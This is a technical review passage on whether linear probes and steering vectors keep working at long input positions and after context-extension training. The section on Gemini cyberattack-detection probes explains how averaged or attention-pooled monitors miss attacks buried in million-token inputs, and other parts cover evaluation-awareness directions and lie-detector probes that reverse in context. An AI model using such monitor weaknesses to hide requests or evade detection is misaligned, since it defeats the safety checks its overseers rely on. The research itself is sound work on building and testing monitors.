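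| Mistral 7B, both stages | 57.5 | 79.4 | 64.1 | 37.0 |

Repairing the model on short texts gives it some ability to use long ones, but training on long sequences adds a lot more and barely lowers short-text scores. Repairing alone therefore doesn't seem to teach the model everything it needs at the new distances.

During restoration, the KL divergence between the original and extended models' next-token predictions fell from 3.14 to about 0.05, so the extended model came close to reproducing the original's outputs on short texts. Yang and colleagues don't report hidden-state similarity, and the two models could still have rather different hidden states despite their similar outputs.

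### What the training window itself changes

Some changes may be unrelated to rotary frequencies. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of books, varying only the length of the training window. Scores on short language-understanding and knowledge tests peaked at a window of around 2,048 tokens and then declined, while language-modelling loss was best at around 8,192. Because the models were trained from scratch, the decline can't be explained by forgetting earlier abilities or by altering the rotary frequencies of an already trained model.

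Their explanation is that a model with more relevant text in its context needs to store less information in its weights. As the context window grew, the gradients (the signals that update the weights) became smaller in the feed-forward blocks relative to the attention blocks. Other research links feed-forward blocks to stored knowledge and attention to information from the context.

An experiment by Uzunoglu and colleagues supports the link. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on questions accompanied by relevant documents, updating either only the attention blocks or only the feed-forward blocks. Models with updated attention did better when the documents supported the right answer and worse when they supported a wrong one. Models with updated feed-forward blocks performed better without documents.

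A simpler possible explanation for the pretraining result is that models with long windows do worse on short questions because they had little training on short contexts. With a window of 2,048 tokens, about a quarter of predictions have fewer than 500 tokens before them, compared with 1.5 percent for a window of 32,768. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that the best window depends partly on the length of the test questions.

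They didn't compare hidden states, but either explanation implies that longer windows change what the blocks add to the residual stream. Restoring the old attention patterns would not necessarily undo this change.

### Hidden states at the new positions

All the similarity figures describe the first 8,192 positions, which are about 6 percent of the context in the model extended to 128,000 tokens. Nobody seems to have reported whether the extended model's states at token 100,000 resemble the original model's states for similar content at token 1,000. Comparing the two models at token 100,000 would not help, because the original fails there.

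LongReD's short-to-long distillation comes close to the right comparison, because it trains the extended model's hidden states at distant positions to match the original model's states at ordinary positions. But Dong and colleagues don't report how similar the states become, or how similar they would be after ordinary context-extension training.

*Short Data, Long Context* repeated a 2,048-token block 64 times and gave the result to Llama 4 Scout, whose stated context is 10 million tokens. It compared the hidden state of a token near the end of each copy with the same token's state in the first copy. The states became less alike with each layer, but the similarity did not fall steadily with distance. The paper attributes the difference to the rotary angles, but it also describes the copies as unable to attend to one another. If so, the distances between tokens would be the same in every copy,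 and rotation alone should have changed nothing except through rounding. The cause of the difference is therefore uncertain. The experiment also did not test a version of the model from before its context was extended.

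## Whether concept directions hold at longer positions in the same model

Researchers usually find concept directions on short texts, often single sentences, and then apply them at any position in a text. Even if the weights don't change and the input stays within the trained length, hidden states at token 50 differ from those at token 5,000. This difference can harm a probe, depending on how the states shift relative to the concept direction.

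### Offset, scale and direction

Write a linear probe's score as $s = w\cdot h + b$, where a positive score means "true". Let $\mu_T$ and $\mu_F$ be the mean hidden states of true and false statements at some position, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of $w\cdot h$ within each class. How well the probe ranks true statements above false ones depends on

$$d' = \frac{w\cdot(\mu_T-\mu_F)}{\sigma_w}.$$

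For normally distributed scores, the AUC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. Adding the same vector to every state leaves $\mu_T-\mu_F$ unchanged, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose true statements in short texts have a mean of (3, 1) and false ones a mean of (−1, 1). The probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1$, so the mean scores are 2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how different changes on long inputs would affect this probe.

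| Change on long inputs | Mean score, true | Mean score, false | Standard deviation | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Every state moves by (−3, 4) | −1 | −5 | 1 | 57.9% | 0.998 |
| Every state shrinks by half | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.998 |
| The difference between the means turns 60° away from $w$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 84.1% | 0.921 |
| The noise along $w$ doubles | 2 | −2 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.921 |

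The shared offset reduces accuracy the most but is the easiest to correct. The average state moves from (1, 1) to (−2, 5). Subtracting that movement from every late state returns the class means to (3, 1) and (−1, 1), so the old threshold works again. This correction requires only the positional mean, not labelled long texts, but the proportion of true statements must be the same at both positions. If nine in ten late statements were true, the late average would be (−0.4, 5), and the correction would raise the mean score of true statements only to 0.4.

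A change of scale mostly affects the probe's confidence. If the probe converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the probability it gives the average true statement falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Accuracy falls too, because $w\cdot h$ halves while $b$ stays at −1, so the threshold is no longer midway between true and false statements.

In the last two rows, the direction itself works less well, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Fitting a new $w$ at late positions might fix it, if the difference between the means has only changed direction. So when a probe fitted on short texts fails on long ones, the hidden states may still contain the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found this kind of failure in another setting, where the probes were trained on examples that gave no way to tell the truth from the answer prescribed to the model. Probes fitted on more varied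 contexts recovered the truth with an AUC of 1.000 in one model's final layer. The equivalent check for length is to fit a second probe at late positions and compare it with the first.

### Reasons to expect directions to hold or fail

One reason for optimism is that much of the drift may be a shared offset. Subtracting the positional vectors that Dong and colleagues measured would remove that part. The rest may have little effect on the probe's score. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a randomly chosen direction is typically about 1/64 of its length, so a shift of length 10 would move the score by about 0.16 if $w$ has length 1. Concept directions aren't random, though, and could overlap with the drift much more. Stable concept directions would also be easier for later layers to use, because those layers apply the same weights at every position.

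Concept directions may fail at longer positions because a hidden state contains only its own token's information and what attention has brought from earlier tokens. If a claim is false because it contradicts a sentence 10,000 tokens earlier, and attention no longer reaches that sentence, the hidden states of true and false claims become more alike and no probe can separate them. Sentiment in the current sentence should be less affected, since it depends on nearby words. The shift in hidden states may also vary between texts, and subtracting the average shift would then leave that variation as extra noise.

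No published test seems to have checked whether a concept direction holds beyond a model's trained length. The available tests all stay within that length, so they can show whether position and context disturb a direction when the model is working normally, but not how direct extrapolation affects it.

### Probes for million-token inputs to Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes across the largest change in length. They wanted a low-compute way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so they trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. Almost all of the 3,175 training examples were short single prompts. For the long tests, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The long benign prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, within Gemini's limit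 of about a million.

A probe of this kind has to combine the scores of all tokens into one. The simplest design averages them. An attention probe takes a weighted average, with softmax weights that depend on the hidden states. The rolling design computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues also searched about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The table gives percentages, and only the last probe was trained on long inputs.

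| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign inputs | Overall test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention weights, maximum score | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 | 21.93 |
| Rolling attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.74 | 4.76 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |

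Training probes on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones, because the hidden states of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a better probe design performs similarly without that cost. The overall error supports this, but it is a weighted average that also covers short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks. The AlphaEvolve design missed more than three times as many long attacks as the probe trained on long inputs.

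It is also unclear whether the AlphaEvolve search used long attacks. In the paper's description, the search left out jailbreaks and long benign inputs, with no mention of long attacks, but the paper's overview of the data lists no long attacks for validation. This uncertainty doesn't affect the rolling design, which performed about as well.

### Pooling or shifted hidden states

Averaging alone could explain why the first probe failed. Suppose each token of a 200-token attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 500-token prompt the average is 1.4, which is clearly positive. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is −0.999, and removing the attack would change it by only about 0.001. The probe would miss the attack even if every hidden state were the same as in the short prompt.

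The attention probe, like the model's softmax attention, gives the same tokens less weight as the prompt gets longer. If the attack's tokens have attention scores 5 higher than the rest, they get 99 percent of the weight in the short prompt and 3 percent in the long one.

Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, but each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one benign token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59 percent chance. The 44 percent in the table could therefore occur without any shift in the hidden states, although an upward shift in scores at late positions could have contributed.

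The rolling probe gives the best evidence on how much the hidden states changed. It was trained only on short inputs, yet it missed few long attacks and raised few false alarms. If a large shift had made the hidden states unreadable, changing how the probe pools scores shouldn't have helped this much. The simple probes therefore seem to fail mostly because of how they pool scores.

This conclusion rests partly on attacks that don't test late positions. The long attacks put the request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. Because of the causal mask, a request at the start has the same hidden states as in a short prompt. Kramár and colleagues' main results don't separate the three positions. If each made up a third of the set and all the misses fell in one position, the rolling probe's overall miss rate of 3.03 percent would mean a rate of about 9 percent there. That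 is close to its rate on short attacks, so the direction would have held up well even in this worst case. A cleaner test would compare the scores of the same request's tokens at the start and the end, without pooling.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) tested a much smaller change in length and also found only a mild decline in performance. Its probes estimate the range of numbers that a model is likely to predict. Probes trained on sequences of length 10 to 20 stayed reasonably well calibrated on shorter and longer sequences, though further from that range they did slightly worse than probes trained on lengths 3 to 40.

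### Truth directions with text in front of them

Context can change the direction that represents truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage before it. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state that led to the false answer from the one that led to the true answer. They then measured the angle between the truth vectors with and without the passage. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers. The angle was much smaller in the middle layers but never fell to zero.

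The passages were short, averaging between 51 and 658 words. As a control, the study used random text with the same number of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the final-layer truth vector 18 to 22 degrees further than random text did. For company descriptions, which were the longest passages, random text turned it 4 to 11 degrees further than the real descriptions did. So content matters a lot in some cases, but unrelated text can also turn the vector.

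The angles probably exaggerate the damage to a probe. Each vector comes from a single statement and includes noise specific to that statement. If that noise were as large as the common truth direction and independent in the two conditions, the vectors would be about 60 degrees apart even if the common direction hadn't moved. Different directions can also work about equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that different prompt types produced steering vectors with clearly different directions but similar average performance.

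The distance between the true and false states mostly didn't shrink. In Llama's final layer, the squared distance was 1 to 34 percent larger with a passage, depending on the dataset. Results for the other three models were mixed, and the lowest ratio was 0.85. These figures leave out the noise within each class, so $d'$ could have risen or fallen.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more serious change, in which the direction reversed. They fitted a probe for factuality on yes/no questions put to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. Some training examples followed an instruction to answer every question wrongly, so that the probe wouldn't just learn which answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed prewritten conversations and measured a margin, the probe's score for the factual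 answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over questions. An offset shared by both answers cancels out, so a drop in the margin means the difference between the classes has changed.

The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. For example, after a conversation in which the model endorsed the spiritual power of chakras, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones. In a conversation about the model's own consciousness, all answers also moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. Subtracting a mean would remove this offset but not the reversal in the margin.

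Length is an unlikely cause of these reversals. In a scripted argument between two models, the margin moved back and forth as the speakers alternated, while the position only increased. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin. In the chakra conversation, adding one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back.

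The model's answers changed along with its hidden states. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8 percent to zero after the conversation, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction may therefore track what counts as true in the role the model is playing. Even so, the direction would be no more reliable as a lie detector, and such a change has more opportunities to occur in a long conversation than in a short one.

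### Why a fixed steering vector can weaken

Steering depends on one thing that hardly matters for ranking with a probe, the size of the added vector relative to the hidden state. Each block normalises its input, which roughly means dividing it by its norm. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $h$. After steering and normalisation, the component along $v$ is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2+\alpha^2}}.$$

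With $\alpha = 5$, this is 0.45 for a hidden state of norm 10 and 0.24 for one of norm 20. A fixed vector therefore loses almost half its effect on the next block when the norm doubles. Making $\alpha$ proportional to the norm prevents the loss, since $\alpha = 10$ at norm 20 gives 0.45 again.

Rescaling a steered state to its original norm is a common correction, but it doesn't strengthen a weakened steering vector. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes this method, which multiplies the steered state $h'$ by $\lVert h\rVert/\lVert h'\rVert$, where $h$ is the original state. The rescaling protects later layers from unusually large inputs. However, normalisation cancels any common factor, so the next block receives essentially the same input with or without the rescaling.

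The opposite problem occurs when $\alpha$ is large compared with the norm. The normalised state then points almost entirely along $v$, regardless of the input. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a transformer's next-token probabilities in the limit of very large $\alpha$. Late tokens would have this problem if their norms shrank. The evidence on norm drift doesn't establish a large change in either direction. The algebra implies that steering weakens as norms grow, but nobody has yet shown that this matters on long inputs.

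### Steering tests over longer texts

Steering showed no sign of fading at later positions in *VERS* (2026), which added a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer to reduce expressions of doubt in reasoning models' answers. The vector removed 99 to 100 percent of the detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had little effect. However, later tokens can still attend to the earlier additions, so the influence of those additions could accumulate and hide a decline in the effect of each new one.

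Context can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer yes to questions when there was no earlier conversation. Steering along the same direction made it more likely to answer no after the chakra conversation, but had roughly the original effect after the conversation about consciousness. Steering that works in one long context may therefore fail in another.

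Measuring how well the two classes separate at late positions might help predict whether steering will weaken there. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared distance between the class means by the total variance within the classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers. A lower ratio on long inputs would therefore be a reason to expect weaker steering, although the study compared only datasets and layers and did not test different input lengths.

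Steering can also do more harm as the input grows, even if the vector keeps its intended effect. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector $r$ to the queries of an attention head instead of to the hidden states. With strength $\lambda$ and $d$ coordinates per head, the score of token $j$ changes by

$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

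If $\delta_j$ is the same for every token, softmax cancels it. Otherwise, steering moves attention between tokens, and Luo and colleagues found that it often moves attention away from the few tokens the head relies on.

A small loss of this kind reduces attention to the relevant token more in a long text, even when the vector and its effect on the scores are the same. In the earlier example, a head's relevant token scores 10 above all the others. If steering reduces that gap to 8, the token's weight falls from 0.96 to 0.75 at 1,000 tokens, and from 0.57 to 0.15 at 16,384 tokens.

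Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They report that ordinary steering is ineffective when the model has to retrieve information from long inputs. Performance was more robust when they removed the parts of the steering vector that draw attention away from the important tokens, which suggests that redirected attention caused at least some of the loss in performance. The vector acts on queries after normalisation, so the loss doesn't depend on hidden-state norms growing.

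## Whether concept directions survive context-extension training

Dong and colleagues found that a model's hidden states on ordinary texts remain fairly similar after context-extension training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.95. Probes and steering vectors from the original model might therefore keep working. For a probe, this means that a direction found on short texts in the original model still separates the two classes in the extended model. For a steering vector, it means that adding the direction still pushes the output towards the concept. One could work without the other, and either could work on short texts but fail at the new lengths.

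### Why average similarity can't answer the question

If two hidden states of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.94, the second is 0.94 times the first plus a perpendicular part of length $\sqrt{1-0.94^2}$, or 0.34. A concept's component of length 0.1 is much smaller than this perpendicular part.

Suppose hidden states have three coordinates. The first is common to all texts, the second represents the concept and the third represents everything else. In the original model, a true statement has the state (0.995, 0.1, 0) and a false one has (0.995, −0.1, 0). The table shows what could happen to the true statement's state in the extended model.

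| Change | New state | Cosine similarity to the old state |
|---|---|---|
| Concept kept, the rest changes | (0.935, 0.1, 0.341) | 0.94 |
| Concept erased, the rest changes | (0.945, 0, 0.328) | 0.94 |
| Concept reversed, the rest changes | (0.955, −0.1, 0.280) | 0.94 |
| Concept reversed, the rest almost unchanged | (0.995, −0.1, 0) | 0.98 |
| Concept erased, the rest almost unchanged | (1, 0, 0) | 0.995 |

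Hidden states in which a concept's sign has reversed can be more similar to the original states than those in which the sign is unchanged. This concept is guaranteed to keep its sign only if the similarity is above 0.995.

If the perpendicular part pointed in a random direction in 4,096-dimensional space, it would typically change the concept's component by only about a twentieth. But training changes the directions that help reduce the loss, and some of these could be concept directions.

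### Directions carried from base to instruction-tuned models

There seems to be no published test that takes a concept direction from a model and uses it in the context-extended version. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They added a vector to the hidden states of one sentence out of nine and asked Olmo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence had changed. Its accuracy was at chance (11.1 percent) early in pretraining and 89.6 percent in the released base model, which had also gone through context extension. But the released model had a great deal of other training after the previous checkpoint they tested, and they computed new concept vectors for every checkpoint. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a vector computed before context extension still works afterward.

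The nearest evidence comes from instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant. He et al. trained sparse autoencoders on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, then applied them to the instruction-tuned version on about 4,000 chat histories. They report no significant deterioration except at the last layer. When they replaced the hidden states of a middle layer with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one. They caution that errors may matter less on the chat texts. The test also has the same weakness as average similarity, because an autoencoder can reconstruct most of a hidden state and still miss one small concept.

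Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied one concept, whether a prompt comes from a real user or from an evaluation. They fitted its direction separately at several stages of Olmo 3's training. The directions from the three stages after the base model had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. If the noise within each class were the same in all directions, the base model's direction would keep 72 percent of the separation between the classes in the later 7B models. Real noise is uneven, so the loss could be smaller or larger. They did not test the base model's direction in the later models.

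Steering did have a larger effect at each successive stage, even though the direction hardly moved after the first. A model can evidently come to respond differently to nearly the same vector. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, saw something similar in OLMo 2 32B. They steered the model towards positive or negative states while it processed text about one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and asked it to choose a zone. The hidden effect of steering on this choice was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones. The pattern was essentially the same when they built a separate vector for each checkpoint. So when a vector carried over from an earlier checkpoint has a weak effect, the model's use of the concept may have changed rather than the direction.

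In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer to improve mathematical reasoning, then inserted the vectors unchanged into related models. In the table, 1 means the transferred vectors raised accuracy as much as vectors trained on the receiving model did, and 0 means no gain.

| Trained in | Used in | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
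|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base | Mathematics version | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Mathematics version | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |

Steering vectors from the base model kept more than half their benefit after instruction tuning. This is encouraging for context extension, where a direction from an earlier version of a model is also applied to a later one. But the vectors kept only about a third of it in the mathematics versions, so further training can weaken steering vectors a lot, even between models of the same size and family.

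These vectors aren't ordinary concept directions, though. In one of the mathematics models, the last-layer vector worked largely by making the answer start with "To", and adding that word to the prompt produced about three quarters of the gain. Some of the transfer may come from simple effects like this, which related models could share even if they represented concepts differently.

### How context extension differs from instruction tuning

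Instruction tuning normally changes the weights but leaves the rotary frequencies alone. Context extension usually changes both, so the attention scores between tokens change even within a single sentence. When Dong and colleagues extended Llama 3 8B to 32,000 tokens, they raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to 20 million. Over a distance of 20 tokens, rotary pair 10 then rotates by 83 degrees instead of 147, and pair 20 by 6 degrees instead of 19. After the base changes but before the extension training starts, only the first token's hidden states are certain to stay the same, because that token attends only to itself.

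How much context-extension training harms a concept direction may depend on how much attention contributes to the concept. Recognizing "terrible" as negative hardly depends on rotary angles, but recognizing "the city of Lyon is in Spain" as false requires attention to bring "Lyon" and "Spain" together. Sentiment directions might therefore survive better than truth directions, though this is a guess.

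The change in attention may be milder than the angles suggest. *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* (2024) compared attention patterns on texts of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens and found that scaling methods largely maintained the original patterns, while the unscaled model's patterns fluctuated past its trained length. *Short Data, Long Context* found that the updates during context extension were concentrated in particular dimensions, with no clear trend across positions. It concludes that the training refines specific rotary components rather than shifting representations globally. If so, many directions in the residual stream could remain nearly unchanged, though neither paper tested a concept direction.

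Context extension usually continues ordinary next-token prediction, so it is probably less likely than instruction tuning to change how a concept affects the model's behaviour. But the amount of training varies widely, and a direction that survives a short extension stage might not survive a longer one. Dong and colleagues used 1 billion tokens, while *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an extension stage of 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B model.

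### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Researchers often use one direction both to read a concept and to steer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is wise in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, all instruction-tuned. They studied a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

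where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of class means, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. When $\lambda$ is very large, $w_\lambda$ is simply the mean difference. As $\lambda$ gets smaller, the formula gives less weight to directions in which states of the same class vary a lot. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension.

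They adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. Otherwise a direction could seem to steer better just because it disturbed the model more.

The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had $\lambda$ near $\tau$ and AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\tau$ had 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect. This ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The optimum for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 percent, but the gain shrank or disappeared with matched texts for probing and steering.

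A two-dimensional example shows why the two uses can require different directions and how context extension could affect them differently. Suppose the class means differ by (2, 1), and the states within each class have standard deviations of 3 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second. The best probe relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it is much less noisy. Now suppose context extension leaves the means unchanged but raises the second standard deviation to 2.

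| Direction | AUC in the original model | AUC in the extended model |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe for the original model | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Probe refitted on the extended model | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The old probe goes from much better than the mean difference to somewhat worse because it was tuned to noise that has changed. The mean difference would still be the same vector and might steer as well as before. Alternatively, later layers could stop responding to the mean difference while the classes stayed separable, so a probe that still works in an extended model doesn't prove that its direction will steer there. Even within a single model, Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness classifies poorly, with an AUC of only 0.60, but does steer.

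### Carrying a direction into another model

Sadeghi and Becker also carried directions between their three models. Unrelated models use different coordinates, so they fitted linear maps on neutral text without concept labels. One map predicts model B's hidden states from model A's, and another predicts A's from B's:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c.$$

Adding a steering vector $v$ to $h_A$ changes the predicted $h_B$ by $Mv$, since the constant $b$ cancels. A probe $w$ instead computes a number, $w\cdot h_A$, from the hidden state. Substituting the second map gives $w\cdot h_A \approx (N^\top w)\cdot h_B$ plus a constant, so the corresponding probe on $h_B$ is $N^\top w$.

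For example, suppose B is identical to A except that its first coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), which undoes the doubling and keeps the reading the same. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors, which is wrong for probes, the probes kept at most 17 percent of their above-chance performance. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which transfers steering vectors from small models to larger ones, adds the constant to the mapped vector, although by this derivation the constant should cancel.

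With the right rule, carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probes. Carried mean differences kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, which was a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison favors the probes because AUC can't exceed 1. The probes kept 65 to 79 percent of $d'$, the separation between the classes in standard deviations, which was still a larger share than the mean difference's in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases come from only three models, and nine were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps.

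A model and its extended version should have far more in common than Llama and Gemma do, since the extended version starts from the original's weights. A direction therefore probably keeps much of its usefulness on short texts, at least after light training. This is an inference from less closely related models, and these experiments used short questions and reviews, so they provide little evidence about the new lengths.

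The results also confirm that a direction's angle poorly predicts its effect. The sentiment vectors transferred to Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had 72 and 70 percent of its steering effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that similarity and effect can also disagree within a single model. One vector in Gemma 3 12B worked on other datasets without resembling their vectors, while vectors in Qwen3.5 9B were moderately similar but had almost no effect.

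### A test on original and extended models

An experiment on context extension should separate the new frequencies from the new weights. That takes four versions of the same model:

| | Original weights | Further-trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original frequencies | Original model | Control, trained on as many tokens at the original length |
| New frequencies | Scaling without training | Context-extended model |

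Without the control, researchers couldn't tell the effect of extending the context from the effect of any further training. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers published the weights from every stage, and context extension is a separate stage that raises the maximum context length to about 65,000 tokens. Training a control on 50 billion tokens would take a lot of compute, so a first test could use Llama 3 8B and the 1-billion-token extension that Dong and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues suggest another way to separate the changes. In their AdaRoPE experiments, they first froze the weights and tuned only the rotary frequencies and temperatures, then also trained additions to the weights.

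The concepts should differ in how much they depend on attention. A reasonable range would be sentiment in the current sentence, the truth of a well-known fact, and agreement with a statement earlier in the text. A test should use the same labelled passages at every length, with unrelated text in front of them. Useful positions would be under 500 tokens, near the end of the original trained length, and at two and four times that length. The first two positions allow a comparison with the original model, whose hidden states aren't usable at the longer ones.

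For each concept, researchers would compute the mean difference and train a regularised probe on short texts in the original model. They would then test each direction in the other three versions, both unchanged and after transforming it with a map fitted on unlabelled text. The unchanged direction can be used because the hidden states have the same number of coordinates. The text used to fit the map should include late positions and the kinds of token to which the probe is applied. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), steering vectors transferred between two sizes of Gemma 2 never outperformed the receiving model's own vectors and were often weaker, possibly because the map had not been fitted on the prompt-ending tokens from which the vectors came.

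A probe refitted on the extended model at the same position, and tested on new examples, would give the ceiling for reading the concept. Random directions would give a floor, and directions fitted to shuffled labels would give a stricter one, because they tend to lie where the hidden states vary most. The result should be the share of the refitted probe's $d'$ that the old probe keeps. AUC alone could understate the loss, because a probe that lost a third of its $d'$ could fall only from 0.98 to 0.91.

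The steering test also needs a vector refitted on the extended model as its ceiling, since that model may respond less to the concept whichever direction is used. Each vector's strength should be set so that all the vectors change predictions on neutral text equally, measured at the same position as the concept test. Scaling by the norm of the hidden states isn't enough, because Rubin and colleagues warn that equal relative norms may not disturb different checkpoints equally. The test also needs random vectors as a control. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying "I don't know", the share of uncertain wrong answers that became abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points, but random vectors with the same side effect also raised it by 1 to 9 points.

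The copied direction has survived if it matches the refitted one on both short texts and the new lengths. If only the mapped direction matches, the model still represents the concept in a similar way but in shifted coordinates, and unlabelled text is enough to correct the direction. If both fall well short of the refitted direction, researchers would need new labelled examples from the extended model. If even the refitted probe gets worse at the new lengths, the hidden states there carry less linearly readable information about the concept, and choosing another direction can't recover it.
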